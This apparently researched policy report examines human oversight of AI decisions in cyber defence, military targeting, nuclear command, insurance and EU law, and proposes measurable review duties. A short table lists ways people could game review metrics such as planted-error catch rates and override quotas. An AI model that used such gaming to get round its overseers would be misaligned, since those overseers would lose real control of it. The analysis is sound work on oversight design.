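Attackers now often exploit a software flaw before its maker has released a fix. The security company Mandiant tracks the average time between a patch's release and exploitation in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). According to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), the average was 63 days in 2018, fell below zero in 2024 and is now minus seven days, meaning seven days before the patch.

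An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites another measure, the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the first observed attack. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The clock's makers projected that it would fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. The two measures count different things, since the other was already at 63 days in 2018, but both are falling fast. Attackers also exploited more newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025. Rapid7 (2026) counted 146, up from 71 the year before.

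Some defenders may still have time to patch even when the average is minus seven days. For example, the average would be minus seven if attackers exploited half of the flaws 30 days before a patch and the other half 16 days after it. Approving patches quickly would help only with the second half. For the first half, defenders would have to spot the intruder and limit the damage.

The article argues that human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". If an attacker's AI can build an exploit for a flaw within minutes, a defender who sends each AI-written patch to a person for approval may be breached before that person has read it. The article also argues that a reviewer who redoes the AI's work uses up most of the time it saved, while one who doesn't adds little protection.

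Checking work can take much less effort than redoing it, which weakens the dilemma. For example, software can run a patch on a copy of the system and show a person only what broke. But even a quick human check takes minutes, so the dilemma remains for attacks that unfold faster than that.

One reply is to let software take defensive steps that are easy to undo, and keep people in charge of the rest. In the earlier example of a hospital with a suspected intruder, the division might look like this:

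| Step | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside connection for 15 minutes | A brief nuisance | Software |
| Disconnect the server that handles drug orders | Nurses have to order on paper | An analyst |
| Install an AI-written patch | It might break a working system | An analyst, after an automatic test |
| Attack the computers the intruder is using | They may belong to another victim | Senior officials, if anyone |

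Even if only 1% of alarms are real, briefly blocking one connection could easily be worth it, but disconnecting the drug server probably would not be.

Small reversible steps can still add up. If every alarm blocks the same connection for 15 minutes, 96 evenly spaced false alarms would keep it closed all day. An attacker who learned the rule could set off those alarms. The hospital therefore needs a limit on automatic blocks, after which the software has to call a person.

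### Does whoever pauses lose?

The competitive argument is the same reasoning applied to war. If one side lets machines choose and act while the other waits for human approval, the first can act many times before the second acts once. The Cipher Brief article describes this gap in speed as orders of magnitude. A country that insists on careful review might then lose to one that doesn't, in which case its restraint would protect nobody.

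This argument is most convincing when the enemy can use the delay, as with incoming missiles or a spreading cyberattack. It is much less convincing for a fixed building, which will be no harder to hit tomorrow even if the enemy makes decisions faster.

Speed can also do more harm than good. Suppose a fast process strikes 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong, while a slower one strikes 50 and gets 0.5% wrong. The fast process makes about 48 more correct strikes a day and 1.75 more wrong ones. It is better only if the harm from a wrong strike is less than about 28 times the benefit of a correct one. That might be true when an army is about to be overrun, but probably not when the wrong strike could hit a school.

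A lawful strike can still be a mistake. An article in War on the Rocks calls the competitive argument "not necessarily wrong" but "incomplete". It imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. The commander is about to move, so the deadline is real. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks, and a faster system would not settle whether the strike was worth losing them.

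Rival countries could also agree to slow down together, but no authority could enforce the pause the way an exchange enforces a trading halt. Four of the five major nuclear powers have said that humans should control nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), but they have not agreed on what this means in practice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Presidents Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on this because neither would have handed the decision to an AI anyway. Limits on using AI for non-nuclear targeting would be harder to agree on, because both sides want the speed it offers, and harder to verify, because an outsider cannot easily see whether a person really considered a strike.

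Even without an agreement with its rivals, a country can give its own leader more time to decide by making its nuclear forces harder to destroy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that AI could also give leaders more time by analysing warning data faster, though this helps only if they spend that time deliberating. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare could instead leave less time for judgement.

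Much of the work can happen before a crisis. Chambers and colleagues propose a handbook for conflicts with each nuclear-armed rival, setting out what information a president would need, how the decision should be made and which responses the president would rule out. The War on the Rocks article suggests using AI as a permanent critic that tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In peacetime, analysts could use such a critic to review a target list for what would make each strike a mistake and how old the evidence is, and they would have weeks to investigate.

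Prepared options can also narrow people's thinking. Commanders in a hurry may choose from the software's menu without considering what it left out, so staff should write down some options of their own before seeing it. They also need practice in departing from the plan. Chambers and colleagues expect that it will be hard to get senior advisers to take part in exercises, and that anyone who attends only one may rely too heavily on it in a real crisis.

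## What do laws and official rules require of the human check?

Most of the main rules require a person to be involved, and several require someone who understands the system and can refuse its advice. None of the four below sets a minimum time for the check. In the EU, the AI Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers important decisions that a computer makes alone. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and a California law covers health insurers.

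| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must they understand? | Must they have time? | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, as an overseer | Yes | No minimum | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, or on request where an exception applies | Only in guidance | No minimum | Yes, according to guidance |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment, not approval of every shot | Yes, through training and clear displays | No minimum | They must be able to switch functions off |
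| California insurance law | Yes, for denials on medical grounds | Yes, the medical issue | No minimum, only upper limits | Yes, a clinician decides |

### The two European laws

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

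Article 14 also explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system recommends decisions. But awareness is a weak remedy. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The word "effectively" may imply that the person checking must have enough time. But the rule sets no minimum, so a hospital that gives doctors 15 seconds per alert can argue that it complies.

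The strictest part of Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd on camera. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's log must record who they were. An inspector can easily check whether this was done, but two people comparing the same blurred photographs can make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if the rule would be disproportionate, although a false match could do the most harm there.

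These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpones them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act excludes purely military systems.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

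Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

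People who use their right to human intervention often get it too late to change the outcome. An organisation normally has a month to respond to a request. That may be soon enough for someone refused a loan, but not for someone whose rent payment a bank has frozen.

### The Pentagon's rule for weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither the 2023 version nor the original explains what the phrase means.

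There is a case for leaving the required level of human judgment undefined. A crew facing incoming missiles needs a different arrangement from a planner choosing a building to strike next week, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But without a fixed standard, nobody can show that a given level of judgment was too low.

Other, more specific parts of the directive require displays that trained operators can readily understand and that make clear which actions the person performs and which the weapon performs. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive's time limit applies to the weapon. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

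Senior officials must approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A substantial change in the algorithm, the intended targets or the operating environment can trigger a new review, which is sensible because a system may become less reliable when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

The directive exempts some of the fastest weapons from this senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. These systems must still go through testing and ordinary approval, and Patriot's accidents in 2003 show why they need careful scrutiny in advance.

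On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which concerns who has authority rather than whether they have time to use it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

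### Systems that only advise

The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons. Maven suggests and ranks targets but does not fire at them. A person then assigns a weapon to the targets.

The definitions widen this gap. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). But the operator may select a target by accepting the first item on a software-generated list. A missile launched at that target counts as under human direction, however little thought the operator gave the choice.

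The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. How much checking is feasible depends on the time available, and commanders often set the deadline themselves. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also call for appropriate judgment and care.

Extending the directive to every system that gives advice would be hard, because that would include maps, search engines and spreadsheets. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks people and places for attack. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that a government can ban or restrict a physical weapon much more easily than a judgment buried in a process, and urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments must remain human.

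Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Pentagon policy favours speed. The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a new chapter in it that anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring".

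This could change the default for a target nobody has examined from leaving it alone to striking it. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

Companies can try to set limits through contracts. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them in any way it considered lawful. The dispute went to court, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even if Anthropic had received those assurances, they might not have covered Maven, which uses Claude to help people choose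 targets.

British policy has a similar gap. The Ministry of Defence promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry chose 26 companies to build targeting software, under a framework that focuses on the "decide" stage between sensing a target and striking it. A person would check a recommendation at this stage, but the ministry's promise is about weapons rather than targeting software.

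Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web is meant to help its forces identify, decide on and engage targets quickly. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the web's success will depend on organisation and trust as well as technology.

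### International commitments

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The final text instead commits the parties to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided.

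States in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have given themselves two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before. A single state can still block a treaty in 2028, since every party must consent.

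A treaty might not have covered advisory systems anyway. The UN describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) points out that the AI already used in US targeting does not fit that description. States discussed military AI more broadly in Geneva in June, but Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) describes those meetings as informal exchanges.

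Commitments on nuclear weapons are clearer about who decides. The broadest wording may be in the 2022 US nuclear policy review, where the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover software that assesses whether an attack is real. But the promise includes no test of whether the human could catch that software's mistakes in the few minutes available.

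### When human review becomes an exemption

Some civilian agencies use the human check to avoid other safeguards. A 2025 White House budget office memo requires US agencies using "high-impact" AI to take precautions, including impact assessments, staff training and a way for people to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

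*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that the Department of Homeland Security uses this wording as a loophole. The department decided that several immigration-enforcement tools were not high-impact because staff did not rely fully on their output. One is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects a person. The department says the tower merely reports that something is there.

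That is a reasonable defence against false alarms, because an agent who arrives can see whether anyone is present. But the alert also determines where armed agents go, and Froude, of the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that the encounter itself can seriously affect a migrant. She also claims, more generally, that people cannot review an output independently once they have seen it. That is too strong, because reviewers in many experiments reject wrong advice.

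The larger problem is that an agency can say its staff review every output and thereby avoid the impact assessment and training that might show whether the review works. The SCHUFA ruling sets a better test, which is how strongly the final decision depends on the score.

Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can be exempt from that label if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only does preparatory work. The developer must document this judgement, and systems that profile people do not qualify.

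A doctor can sign a decision after barely reviewing it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine procedures.

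California's law, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician competent in the medical issue must decide, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. An Arizona law passed in 2025 adds that the reviewer must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

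Both focus on denials, so insurers can still approve care quickly. This makes sense if wrongly denying treatment does more harm than wrongly paying for it. But California sets only maximum decision times, such as 72 hours for urgent cases. These limits protect patients from long waits but don't stop a clinician from spending 1.2 seconds on a denial.

### Responsibility without control

A duty to review can make someone accountable for errors they could not have caught. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator takes the blame and so protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

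*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job well. Article 14 and the directive deal mainly with the first two. Even on those two, an overseer can have a stop button and good training but no time to find out that a particular recommendation is wrong.

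Faas and colleagues also ran workshops that resemble this situation. They told participants that university rules required a human to oversee an AI that graded tests, then gave them 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this frustrating and ineffective. If a participant had signed off on the results, a student with a wrong grade could have blamed that participant, even though they had followed the rules and done their best.

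But if reviewers were never answerable for errors, they would have less reason to look carefully and could use lack of time as an excuse. The sensible approach is to hold reviewers responsible for errors they could have caught with the time and evidence they had, and to hold the institution responsible for how much time and evidence it gave them. A hospital sets its own staffing, and an insurer decides how many denials each doctor must handle.

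Spatola proposes that governments test whether reviewers can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, and whether they can override it in practice as well as on paper. After an accident, such tests would also provide evidence about who was at fault.

### Duties that someone can measure

Legislators in some older fields have already set numerical requirements for human review. US laboratory rules limit a technician examining cervical smears to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That works out at 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides judged normal before it reports those results.

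When a computer picks out parts of a slide and the technician looks only at those, the slide counts as half a slide toward the limit, so a technician can review 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each. The technician will not see anything the computer leaves out, though that may be fine if the computer rarely misses anything.

EU aviation rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by a break of at least 10 minutes. Airports can also train and test screeners by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which is a form of planted error.

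The AI Act, the GDPR and the 2023 directive contain nothing comparable. They give people some power to refuse or stop a system, but set no minimum review time, catch rate or override rate. Legislators could add such measures, although people could game all of them:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Whether reviewers had time to look | Leave a case open while doing other work |
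| Catch rate on planted errors | Whether reviewers find mistakes | Plant obvious errors, or reject everything |
| Override rate | Whether anyone ever refuses | Reject some recommendations at random |
| Power to delay | Whether refusal is possible under pressure | Grant it on paper and punish those who use it |

A minimum review time does not guarantee attention, but it forces an institution to have enough staff for the recommendations it acts on. At five minutes each, 600 recommendations require 50 hours of review. An institution with only 20 hours of staff time would have to hire people or act on fewer recommendations, and could no longer hide the shortage by rushing reviewers. The rule would be useless for missile defence, where the review has to happen before the attack.

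A catch rate measures performance more directly, but it needs a large sample. Suppose the law required reviewers to catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would fail about 37% of the time. Pooling results across a team would be fairer. Inspectors should also record how many correct recommendations the team rejects, because a team that rejects everything will catch every planted error.

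The override rate is the worst target of the four. If a system is right 95% of the time and reviewers reject 5% of its recommendations at random to meet a quota, accuracy falls to 90.5%. An override rate near zero is still a good reason to investigate.

The power to delay is the hardest to quantify, but it might have mattered most for the school in Minab. A rule could let any reviewer delay a planned strike for 24 hours without a superior's permission, unless a commander certifies in writing that waiting would be dangerous. Commanders could abuse this by certifying every strike as urgent, but an inspector could check for that by comparing the certificates with what happened in the cases that were delayed anyway.
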